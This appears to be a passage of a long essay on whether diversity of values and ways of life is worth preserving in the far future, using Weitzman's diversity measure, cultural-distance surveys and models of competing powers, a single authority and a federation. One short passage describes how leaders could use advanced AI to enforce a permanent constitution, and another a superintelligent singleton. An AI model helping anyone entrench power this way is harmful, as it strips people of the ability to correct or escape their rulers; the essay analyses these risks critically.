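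They also suggest that nobody can coherently want moral diversity. Someone who thinks equality between men and women is a moral good must also think that everyone should value it. If she prefers a world in which many people don't, she is either contradicting herself or treating equality as a matter of taste. This is a strong objection to anyone who prefers, all things considered, that some people reject what she believes is right, but it doesn't apply to someone who sees something good in their disagreement and still hopes they will change their minds. Baum and Owe's preference for morally varied people in the capsule could be of this limited kind, since those people's disagreement would harm nobody.

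### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the competing explanations by changing one feature of a case at a time and giving each version to a different group of people.

| Possible source of the preference | Change to the case | Result that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined boredom | Ask each group how happy the people in one world are, without mentioning the other world | People rate the uniform world as less happy, despite being told its welfare |
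| Hedging | Say that all the kinds are equally good, or that nobody knows how good they are | The preference is much stronger when nobody knows |
| Preference for variety within one's own life | Give the experiences to one person who remembers them, one who forgets each in turn, or many separate people | The preference is strong only for the person who remembers |
| A spectator's pleasure | Describe the ten ways of life vividly, or say only that they differ | The preference is much stronger after the vivid description |
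| Dislike of copying | Say that a planner made the societies identical, or that they became so by chance | The preference is much stronger when a planner made them |

If most people still preferred variety in the version of each case that removed the suspected cause, critics would need another explanation for the preference. It would be less decisive if the preference disappeared. A vivid description might produce the preference by entertaining people, but it might also help them understand what a uniform world would lack. And if people forgot their own interest in variety only when a case became very abstract, they might have stopped thinking about the worlds it described.

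Researchers could test attitudes to moral diversity by combining the students' questionnaire with Schwitzgebel's planet. One group could compare two distant planets with equally happy people, one where everyone shares the same moral views and one where views differ. A second group could make the same comparison for music, food and dress. Two more groups could make these comparisons while imagining that they lived on the planets. If people objected to moral differences only when they had to live among them, the likely cause would be friction. If they objected even on a planet they would never visit, but welcomed differences in music and food there, they would probably be treating opposing moral views as errors.

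## Measuring how far apart value systems are

Even if experiments showed that people value variety for its own sake, they would not show how much more diverse one future is than another. Someone who uses diversity only to break ties has to know which of two futures is more diverse. Someone who would give up welfare for diversity also has to know by how much, and how much welfare each unit of diversity is worth. The earlier figure of 27 units for nine additional ways of life was a single invented answer to both questions.

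### Weitzman's measure

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, showed how to calculate the diversity of a whole collection from the distances between its members, where a distance is a number for how unlike two things are. Pick one member, take the diversity of the rest, and add the distance from that member to its nearest neighbour among them. Repeat this for every member. The largest result is the diversity of the collection:

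V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S∖i) + d(i, S∖i)]

Here S∖i is the collection without member i, and d(i, S∖i) is the distance from i to the nearest remaining member. The calculation starts from the score of a single member on its own, which is zero in the examples below. A higher starting score would add the same amount to every future that has at least one civilization.

Suppose civilizations A and B are 2 apart, and C is 10 from each of them. A and B score 2 as a pair, and either of them paired with C scores 10. Adding C to A and B gives 2 + 10, and adding A to B and C gives 10 + 2, so all three score 12. If C dies out, the score falls by 10, but if A dies out, it falls by only 2, because B is close to A and remains. The measure reflects two of Stirling's three components, variety and disparity, but not balance.

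If the ten ways of life in Federated were each 10 apart from the others, their diversity score would be 90, and each point would have to be worth at least 0.22 units of welfare to make up for the 20 missing units. If they were each only 1 apart, the score would be 9, and each point would have to be worth at least 2.2 units. How much welfare a point of diversity is worth is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the measure.

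Weitzman's measure works best when the distances fit a family tree. If distance is the time since two species last shared an ancestor, the two greatest distances among any three species are equal, as they are for A, B and C. Lions and tigers, for instance, are equally far from wolves. But societies also borrow from each other, so the distances between them may not fit a tree. English, for example, has a Germanic grammar and a largely French and Latin vocabulary.

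The economists Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, point out an odd result that can arise when distances don't fit a tree. Suppose D and E are 6 apart, E and F are 8 apart, and D and F are 10 apart. D adds 6 points if it joins E alone, but 8 if it joins E and F. We would expect a newcomer to add less, or at most the same, when there is already more variety.

### Which civilization to save first

Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied his measure to the world's fifteen species of crane. He took the distances between species from DNA comparisons. After consulting specialists, he made rough estimates of each species' chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. He then calculated, for each species, how much expected diversity would rise if that species became slightly safer.

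Making the sandhill crane safer added more than twice as much to diversity as making the whooping crane safer, even though the sandhill crane had only a 1 per cent chance of dying out and the whooping crane had a 35 per cent chance. This is because the whooping crane has several close relatives and the sandhill crane has none. Weitzman remarks that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often really mean that it is beautiful or majestic.

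He also found that it can be better to protect the safer of two close relatives. Suppose C is sure to survive, A has a 40 per cent chance of dying out and B a 10 per cent chance. Losing A lowers diversity by 2 points if B survives and by 10 if B dies out too, so A's survival adds 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8 points on average. Likewise, B's survival adds 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 points. Lowering B's risk by ten percentage points therefore raises expected diversity almost twice as much as lowering A's by ten, because B is more likely to be the only survivor of the pair.

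A rescuer also has to consider costs, and whatever else makes each civilization worth saving. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a formula for ranking conservation projects. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains its terms, which combine as follows:

Priority = (distinctiveness + other value) × gain in the chance of survival ÷ cost

Noah loads species in order from the top of the list until the ark is full. A species' other value includes, for example, the usefulness of goats or the charm of pandas. For a civilization, it would include the welfare of its people.

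Suppose B is sure to survive, and A and C each have 5 units of other value. One unit of resources would raise A's chance of survival by 30 percentage points or C's by 10. A's priority is (2 + 5) × 0.3, or 2.1, and C's is (10 + 5) × 0.1, or 1.5, so A gets the resources first although C is much more distinctive. If each point of distinctiveness counted three times as much, C would come first, with 3.5 to A's 3.3. The formula also gives the people of an unusual civilization a better chance of rescue than equally needy people elsewhere, which raises the same problem of equal respect as Livermore's medicine case.

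### Counting attributes instead of distances

*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) starts from attributes instead of distances. Each attribute has a weight, and the diversity of a collection is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. An attribute counts once, however many members share it. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, for example, so saving both preserves less diversity than the sum of what each would preserve alone.

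Suppose two of the three civilizations, A and B, share attributes with a total weight of 8, and each also has attributes of its own with a weight of 2. The third, C, has attributes with a weight of 10 that neither of the others has. The total weight is 22. Losing C reduces it by 10 and losing A reduces it by 2, the same losses as on Weitzman's measure. The two approaches always agree about these losses when attributes are nested, as they are in biology, where every whale is a mammal and every mammal is a vertebrate.

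The two approaches can disagree when attributes overlap. Suppose instead that A and B share a religion with a weight of 10, A and C share a form of government with a weight of 2, and B and C share a musical tradition with a weight of 2. C also has its own philosophy, with a weight of 8. If the distance from one civilization to another is the total weight of the attributes that the first has and the second lacks, A and B are still 2 apart, and C is still 10 from each. Weitzman's measure therefore gives the same results as before. But B or C now shares every attribute A has, so on the attribute approach losing A doesn't reduce diversity, while losing C reduces it by 8.

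Nehring and Puppe report that distances between pairs generally determine diversity only if attributes don't form a loop like this one. Loops are likely because civilizations borrow from one another, which favours counting attributes. But counting attributes takes much more information. Ten civilizations have 45 distances between them, while 1,023 groups of one or more civilizations might share some attribute, and each group's attributes need a weight.

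Neither measure takes account of how common each civilization is. If C shrank from thirty star systems to one, the scores would stay the same. Nehring and Puppe suggest a third measure that does count abundance. Imagine a traveller who visits k star systems at random, perhaps the same one more than once, and add up the weights of the attributes she encounters. If a share q of all systems has a given attribute, it contributes on average

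weight × [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

The last row of the table assumes two visits, nested attributes, and equal shares for whichever civilizations remain.

| Measure | All three | Without A | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman's distances | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Nested attributes | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Overlapping attributes | 22 | 22 | 14 |
| Two random visits | 14.89 | 15.00 | 11.00 |

Losing C is the worst loss in all four rows, but the effect of losing A varies. Losing A slightly raises the last score, because the traveller becomes less likely to spend both visits on similar civilizations. If she made three visits, losing A would instead lower the score from 17.56 to 17.50. With two visits, the score is highest when C holds about 47 per cent of the systems, rather than when the civilizations have equal shares, because no other civilization has C's attributes.

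Nehring and Puppe suggest that the random draws could represent either which members survive into the future or what an observer with limited time sees. On both interpretations, abundance matters for its effects. The isolation test has no disasters or travellers, so anyone who wants to count abundance there needs a different reason, such as Hurka's idea that later members of a kind add less value.

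### The cultural distance between nations

All these calculations used invented distances, but Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) estimated real ones in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*. Psychologists have mostly studied people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, above all the United States, and the researchers wanted to know how different other populations are. They adapted the fixation index, which geneticists use to compare the variation between populations with the total variation. They applied it to answers from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, values and behaviour, instead of to genes.

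If 60 per cent of one nation and 40 per cent of another answer yes to a yes-or-no question, two people from the same nation have a 48 per cent chance of disagreeing. Two people picked at random from an equal mix of the nations have a 50 per cent chance. The index is the difference between the two chances as a share of the second, (50 − 48) ÷ 50, or 0.04. If 90 per cent of one nation and 10 per cent of the other said yes, it would be 0.64. It reaches 1 only if everyone in one nation says yes and everyone in the other says no. Averaging over many questions gives the cultural distance between the nations.

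*Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* reports that the data came from 170,247 people in 85 nations between 2005 and 2014. The study applied the index to foreign students on an American business course, whose home nations were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States. On a single yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.192 would result if about 72 per cent of one nation and 28 per cent of the other said yes. Even at that distance, roughly four fifths of the variation in answers is within the two nations. If future civilizations resemble present nations in this respect, most disagreement about values will be within each civilization.

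The results don't seem to depend on one formula. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained models to predict people's countries from their survey answers, and used the models' results as another measure of distance. They replicated the earlier findings about distances from the United States and from China. But both measures are based on the World Values Survey, so any fault in its questions could affect both.

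Researchers have mostly used the index as a scale of distance from the United States. Two nations equally far from the United States may be very far from each other, so calculating Weitzman's measure requires the distance between every pair. The distances also change over time. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* describes a recalculation with surveys from 1981 to 2017, a period in which opinions on subjects such as homosexuality changed greatly in many countries.

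*The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* compares countries by the foods and drinks that interest Facebook users in each one. These interests may be a good guide to how people live, but they may not measure values, since two countries where coffee is popular can still differ in their religious beliefs.

### Whether answers reveal values

People's answers to a survey may be a poor guide to the values their society acts on, because they may say what they think they ought to believe or what their government wants to hear. People in two nations might both rate honesty and equality very highly but act very differently when honesty would hurt their interests or equality would require higher taxes.

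Sincere answers can also mislead. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe present agreement about health and wealth, and because of it a survey might find almost no distance between two peoples who would want to do completely different things with a galaxy.

Researchers could compare decisions instead, perhaps by giving each society the same hundred dilemmas and counting how often their choices differ. But societies with the same values may choose differently because they disagree about facts. If one bans a medicine that another requires, both may care about health and disagree only about whether the medicine is safe.

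Measured distances also depend on which questions the survey includes. Suppose society P is devout and divides wealth equally, Q is devout and lets people keep whatever they earn, and R is secular and divides wealth equally. Two societies score 0 on each question about a subject they agree on and 1 on each question about a subject they don't, and the distance between them is their average score. If nine questions in ten are about religion and the rest are about wealth, P and Q are 0.1 apart, P and R are 0.9 apart, and Q and R are 1 apart. On Weitzman's measure, losing R then reduces diversity by 1, and losing Q reduces it by only 0.2. If nine questions in ten are about wealth instead, the two losses are swapped. We can't tell from the distances which survey is better, because that depends on whether religion or the division of wealth matters more. The title of Baumgärtner's *Why the measurement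 of species diversity requires prior value judgements* states a similar conclusion even for species.

The questions also have to make sense to the people who answer them. A survey about marriage and parental authority can compare Sweden with Egypt, but it would be hard to use in a civilization whose members never marry and grow up without parents. Researchers would have little to compare, even though such a civilization might be the most distant of all.

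### Distant because cruel

Suppose a fourth civilization, Z, tortures people for public entertainment and is 50 away from each of A, B and C. Adding Z raises the group's score on Weitzman's measure from 12 to 62. Noah's formula can count the torture as negative other value, but Z may still rank above A. If the torture makes the world 40 units worse, Z has a net value of 50 − 40 = 10, while A has only 7. Z would then rank first if both cost the same to save and would gain the same chance of survival.

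Capping distance, as the fixation index does, would limit the reward for being extreme, but Z could still reach the maximum while two good civilizations that resembled each other scored close to zero. Weighting attributes works better. A distance of 50 combines Z's songs with its tortures, but someone who lists Z's attributes can give the songs a weight of 3 and the tortures a weight of zero. Nehring and Puppe don't allow negative weights, so she would have to subtract the harm separately. People who disagreed about which differences are worth having would also calculate different amounts of diversity for the same galaxy.

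### Livermore's distances between experiences

Livermore proposes applying Weitzman's measure to experiences. He rejects measures that only sort things into types, partly because they would treat two species of ant as no more alike than an ant and a primate. People also don't fall neatly into groups, and he notes that attempts to force them into groups have done great harm.

His version of the calculation is simpler than Weitzman's. It starts with any member, repeatedly adds whichever remaining member is nearest to those already chosen, and sums the distances. Both methods give 12 for A, B and C, but for D, E and F his gives 6 + 8, or 14, while Weitzman's gives 16.

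Livermore considers finding a suitable measure of distance the main difficulty. Some comparisons seem easy. A horse's experiences are more like another horse's than a cat's, and more like a cat's than an octopus's. Two American students have more in common with each other than with a Sumerian farmer of 2500 BCE. To put numbers on such differences, he suggests treating each life as a distribution over kinds of experience and comparing lives by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For each kind of experience, the symmetrical form of this measure multiplies the difference between the two lives' shares by the logarithm of the ratio of those shares, then adds up the results.

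Suppose one person spends 80 per cent of her waking hours in prayer and 20 per cent in trade, while another does the reverse. The distance between their lives is 2 × 0.6 × ln 4, or about 1.66. If the shares were 99 and 1 per cent, it would be about 9. But if one of them never prayed, the distance would be infinite, so a single minute of an experience that nobody else had could outweigh every other difference in the galaxy. Livermore would have to adjust the formula, for example by assuming that every life contains at least a trace of every kind of experience, and the size of that trace would affect the results. The Saturation View leaves similar room for choice in how it maps experiences.

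Livermore doesn't claim anyone could do the full calculation, and he leaves open whether his theory should use numbers at all. He thinks the index can still guide rough judgements, because it implies that new experiences add most when they are very different from existing ones. If nine worlds were monasteries, the founder of a tenth could conclude that traders would add more than monks would, without calculating either amount.

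## Competing powers, a single authority and a federation compared

Even if a founder can judge only roughly how much a new way of life adds, she can work out how much it would have to add to change her choice. Suppose she values a future at its total welfare plus a fixed weight, w, for each way of life beyond the first. Unified has only one way of life, so it is worth 1,000 whatever w is. Competing and Federated each have nine more, so they are worth 900 + 9w and 980 + 9w respectively.

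Competing is better than Unified only if each extra way of life is worth more than about 11.1 units of welfare (9w > 100), or 1.1 per cent of all the welfare in Unified. Federated is better than Unified only if each extra way of life is worth more than about 2.2 units (9w > 20). Federated is better than Competing at any weight, because it has the same ways of life and 80 more units of welfare.

| Weight of each extra way of life | Unified | Competing | Federated |
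|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 980 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 909 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 945 | 1,025 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,035 | 1,115 |

These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on how much rivalry reduces welfare. If the ten powers mostly traded and argued, and lost 1 per cent of welfare instead of 10, Competing would start from 990 and be better than Federated at any weight.

The result also assumes that the central authority preserves all ten ways of life. If its schools and courts reduced them to five, Federated would be worth 980 + 4w, and Competing would be better than Federated whenever w was above 16. If only two survived, Federated would never be the best of the three, because it would overtake Unified only when w was above 20, and Competing would already be well ahead of both at that point.

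Giving each additional way of life the same weight is also a simplification. If the second added 10 units and each further one added half as much as the one before, the nine beyond the first would add 19.96 units in total, and Unified would stay just ahead of Federated. The formula also gives no value to independence itself. A founder who thought each independent power beyond the first was worth 9 units would prefer Competing to Federated, but because of the independence of its powers rather than the variety of its ways of life.

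### Many values without many powers

Dividing power among several independent states doesn't necessarily preserve more diversity of values than a single authority would. An independent state can live by its own ideals, but a single authority may also protect many ways of life. Even the 10,000 to a million disagreeing powerholders that Forethought recommends could all be citizens of one republic. Rival states may also become more alike, perhaps because of their rivalry.

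Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how this could happen. He imagines a population of minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Some spend part of their time on humour, art, love and games, while others only work. The workers produce more, make more copies of themselves and gradually take over. A government could tax the workers and subsidize everyone else, but it would then produce less than a neighbouring power without this policy and lose ground to it. A power that foresaw this might cut back on art and games before any neighbour overtook it.

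The same pressure could affect the ten powers in Competing. Monks who pray six hours a day have six fewer hours to build warships. If every civilization gave up its prayers, festivals and long meals to keep pace with the others, all ten powers might end up with the same way of life. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could prevent this, because it has no outside competitors to punish it for producing less than it could.

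He says we have no strong reason to assume either that competition will turn out this badly or that it won't. His argument is also weaker if the more productive powers cannot conquer the others. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that star systems might be a case of "defence-dominance", in which territory is much easier to hold than to take. A monastery world with good enough defences could then stay poor for a million years without being conquered. It would still lose the race to settle empty systems, so variety would survive without balance, with the monks holding one system and the hardest workers holding almost all the rest.

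### What a single order could permit

Bostrom thinks a singleton could interfere very little. If it were a superintelligent machine, people might hardly notice it in their daily lives, because it would enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. It could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonize space. It might even increase the diversity within its borders if this served its goals, and Bostrom suggests a good singleton might deliberately maintain many different societies in case some went wrong.

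The best-known design for a single order with many ways of life is the framework for utopia in Nozick (1974), *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick supposes that everyone can create any world they can imagine, and that its inhabitants can leave to create worlds of their own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another they would rather live in. Because people want different things, no single world can be everyone's utopia. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls Nozick's solution a "meta-utopia", in which people can build and join many different worlds.

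In real life, people cannot create worlds by imagining them, so Nozick proposes a minimal state in which they can form whatever communities they like but cannot force anyone to join. A community may be strict, or share all its property, as long as its members have chosen it. The central authority mainly stops communities from invading one another and settles their disputes. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes a further argument that even if one pattern were ideal for everybody, human relationships are so complex that probably nobody could design it in advance.

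Federated resembles this framework, but most members of its ten peoples were born into them, while Nozick's communities last only as long as people choose them. If all the young people on a monastery world left, Nozick would let the monasteries close. His case for many communities is that people want different things, not that variety has value in itself. If everyone came to want the same life, the framework would contain only one kind of community, and he would have no reason to object.

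MacAskill would give a central order a larger role. In *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on how present choices affect the long term, he says he would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but that if some values will be locked in whatever we do, they should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*). According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill wants free speech, fairly free migration so that people can leave unattractive societies, and charter cities that try out different institutions.

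MacAskill also supports rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him as arguing that a society does not become morally superior by having more children or a faster-growing economy. Nozick would let a way of life spread as far as people voluntarily adopted it, whereas MacAskill would limit its spread so that people could keep comparing it with others. For him, variety is a means to moral progress, so he could accept a more uniform world if open inquiry eventually led to one.

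### Reasons not to trust the authority

The values calculated so far are for futures that last. But an authority strong enough to protect ten peoples from one another could also oppress them. Bostrom points out that when one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better societies abroad, but none of this is possible under a bad singleton.

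Someone could capture the authority gradually. Forethought describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty. Advanced AI could make their power permanent. The leaders could train a system to enforce their constitution, keep copies of it in many places, and consult the original whenever they suspected that its successors had changed. If they could also design the next generation, they could make people who would never want to rebel, so they wouldn't need secret police.

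Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, doubts that a long-lived power would keep its values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, but their values often change. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular regime will last forever, but a bad one could still harm the people living under it for ten thousand years.

Suppose each extra way of life is worth 5 units, so that Federated is worth 1,025 and Competing 945. If capture of Federated's authority would reduce the value of the future to zero, Federated has the higher expected value only if the chance of capture is below about 7.8 per cent. If capture would destroy only half the value, the limit rises to about 15.6 per cent. Unified also depends on one authority, so a welfarist should prefer Competing to Unified if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that someone will capture that authority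 and destroy all the value.

Even an honest authority has to exclude some values. Nozick's framework excludes a religion that commands its followers to conquer unbelievers, or a people that forbids its members to leave. MacAskill's exploratory world would be uncomfortable for many more groups. Schliesser objects that preserving a plurality of values is not the same as tolerating people who are closed-minded and wary of moral experiments. Following Kukathas, he thinks it is very bad for people to be implicated in ends their conscience rejects, and he expects people in that position to resist. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book, adds that openness and flexibility are controversial values that future generations may regret, though it still calls an open society the most prudent choice.

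Competition between independent powers also makes some ways of life impossible, which weakens this objection. A people that refuses on principle to make weapons could live safely in a federation for as long as the peace held, but among competing powers it might be the first to disappear. Someone who values variety therefore has to ask which losses are greater.

The variety that an authority protects may also be shallow. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, notes that the one political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China. Those cities could try new economic rules only because the central government let them, and they could not try a different central government. If Federated's authority decided how all ten peoples taxed, punished and educated, and left them their songs and festivals, they would still count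 as ten ways of life but would differ much less. If they differed only a quarter as much as independent civilizations would, and the weight fell in proportion from 5 units to 1.25, Federated would be worth about 991, and Unified would be better.

### Whether rivals would stay independent

A defender of the single order can reply that Competing may not last either. One power might conquer the other nine, or war might unite them in some other way. Bostrom imagines advanced beings who can prove that they have permanently committed to an alliance. If such an alliance won a general war, its members could live in peace forever, but they would then be a singleton formed by destructive means. In his later essay he says that Earth-originating life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human organization has grown from bands to nation states and international institutions.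 That trend is suggestive, but large empires have also broken up many times.

War can start even when neither side wants it. In *Meet the Players*, a chapter on how people with different values can cooperate, Bob fears that Alice will attack, so he considers striking first. Alice expects this and tries to weaken him before he can. The chapter calls this a Hobbesian trap. It predicts that values will drift too far apart for any grand strategy to suit everyone, and recommends that people trade when both sides want to and otherwise leave each other alone. This is good advice for the ten powers, but it works only if each trusts the others to follow it.

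Schliesser, in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, argues that value pluralism does not require permanent war. He would look for practices and institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. For example, the ten powers might promise that if any one is attacked, the other nine will always defend it. An ambitious power may ignore a weak promise, but an alliance that is strong enough to defeat any member and certain to last begins to look like a central authority. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible form of singleton. The best version of Competing may therefore differ only in degree from the loosest version of Federated.

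The earlier calculation left out the risk of conquest. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one power will conquer the rest and ruin everything, Competing's expected value falls from 945 to 756, and Federated is better as long as the chance of capture is below about 26 per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and both are likely to depend on the same technology. For instance, surveillance that helps an authority keep the peace also helps a usurper stay in power.

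Strong defences would make conquest less likely, but they would not prevent value lock-in. Forethought points out that if nobody can take a star system by force, whoever settles it first may keep it indefinitely, and that a single country could also use AI to make its own constitution permanent. The result could be ten fixed value systems instead of one, which would preserve diversity. Some of those systems might be good, but people born under the bad ones would be no freer than the subjects of a bad single authority.

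### Keeping the question open

Keeping a choice open can be worthwhile even when one option currently looks better, because people may learn more about what is valuable. Economists call this benefit option value. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that each extra way of life is worth 10 units and a 90 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. If the founders had to decide once and for all, they would choose Unified, worth 1,000 units, over Federated, worth an average of 989.

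Now suppose they will know the answer after a tenth of the available time. They could start with Federated, keep it if variety proves valuable, and otherwise let the ten peoples merge. Federated would be worth 1,070 in the first case and 998 in the second, where welfare would be lower for only a tenth of the time. The average is about 1,005, so starting with Federated is now the better choice. This holds as long as the answer arrives within a little under two fifths of the available time.

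This reasoning assumes that merging peoples is easier than creating them. If Unified could found nine new ways of life as soon as the answer arrived, starting with Unified would be slightly better, at about 1,006. Settlers who bring ten old traditions with them have more reason to wait than founders who would have to invent all ten, because the settlers could not recreate a tradition once everyone had forgotten it. The citizens of Unified might also not want to look for alternatives they had never seen.

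MacAskill's more recent work makes keeping options open a general aim. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a viatopia as a society that doesn't know its final destination but is well placed to reach a very good one. Such a society would keep a wide range of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

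The last of these conditions conflicts with the first. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects on *Overcoming Bias* that any central power able to limit competition between nations, or to make the world pause for centuries of reflection, could also fix values permanently. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under free competition, and doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

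MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests avoiding a permanent commitment at the start. Delegates from every country might meet for a month and agree on a constitution that lasts only a year. They could spend that year negotiating the next one, and repeat the process for as long as they needed. Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that a series of constitutions that each last longer than the one before could also describe a world sliding gradually into lock-in.

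As a safeguard, power could return to the ten peoples whenever they failed to agree on a renewal. But the authority might refuse to step down, and the peoples could remove it only if they had kept enough force of their own. Keeping that force would bring back some of the danger of war that the authority existed to remove. Option value therefore favours a weak and temporary authority over a strong and permanent one, but only while the chance of war among the peoples stays low.

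### What each position favours

On the original figures, Competing does not rank first under any of the main positions. People who come to prefer it usually do so because they distrust a single authority or value something no peacekeeper could allow. The table assumes that all ten ways of life are good and that someone who captured a central authority would ruin everything.

| Someone who believes that | Prefers | Would change her mind if |
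|---|---|---|
| Only welfare matters | Unified | Capture was more than 10 per cent likely and rivals were safe from conquest; she would then prefer Competing |
| Each extra way of life makes the world better | Federated, if each is worth more than 2.2 units | The authority allowed only shallow differences, or someone was likely to capture it |
| Variety is good only as part of a unified whole | Federated, with some contact among the peoples, if their variety is worth more than 20 units | Contact made the peoples alike, or they had almost nothing in common |
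| Similar experiences add less and less value, as in the Saturation View | Unified, at the scale of 100 systems | Value levelled off after far fewer copies; she would then prefer Federated |
| A wider range of basic goods is better | Federated, if the wider range is worth more than 20 units | She gave great weight to goods that peace rules out, such as martial glory; she would then prefer Competing |
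| Valuable things that already exist deserve to be kept | Whichever good order already exists | The alternative was much better |
| Most differences in values are errors | Unified, under the correct values | Whoever chose the values did no better than chance |
| Variety matters only for safety and discovery | Unified, because the welfare totals already count those benefits | The dangers or the open questions were greater than the totals assume |
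| Peoples have a claim to govern themselves | Whichever order the peoples accept | The order stopped them from governing themselves or changing its terms |

The table ranks the three futures as places to live, but how people get there also matters. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force could be damaging and risky where opponents have significant power. Suppose Competing already exists and one power starts a war to turn it into Federated. If the war permanently emptied nine of the 100 star systems, the remaining 91 would have a total welfare of about 892, less than the 900 that all 100 had under Competing. Even if all ten ways of life survived, the war would have made the future worse, and the conquered peoples would also have grounds for complaint.
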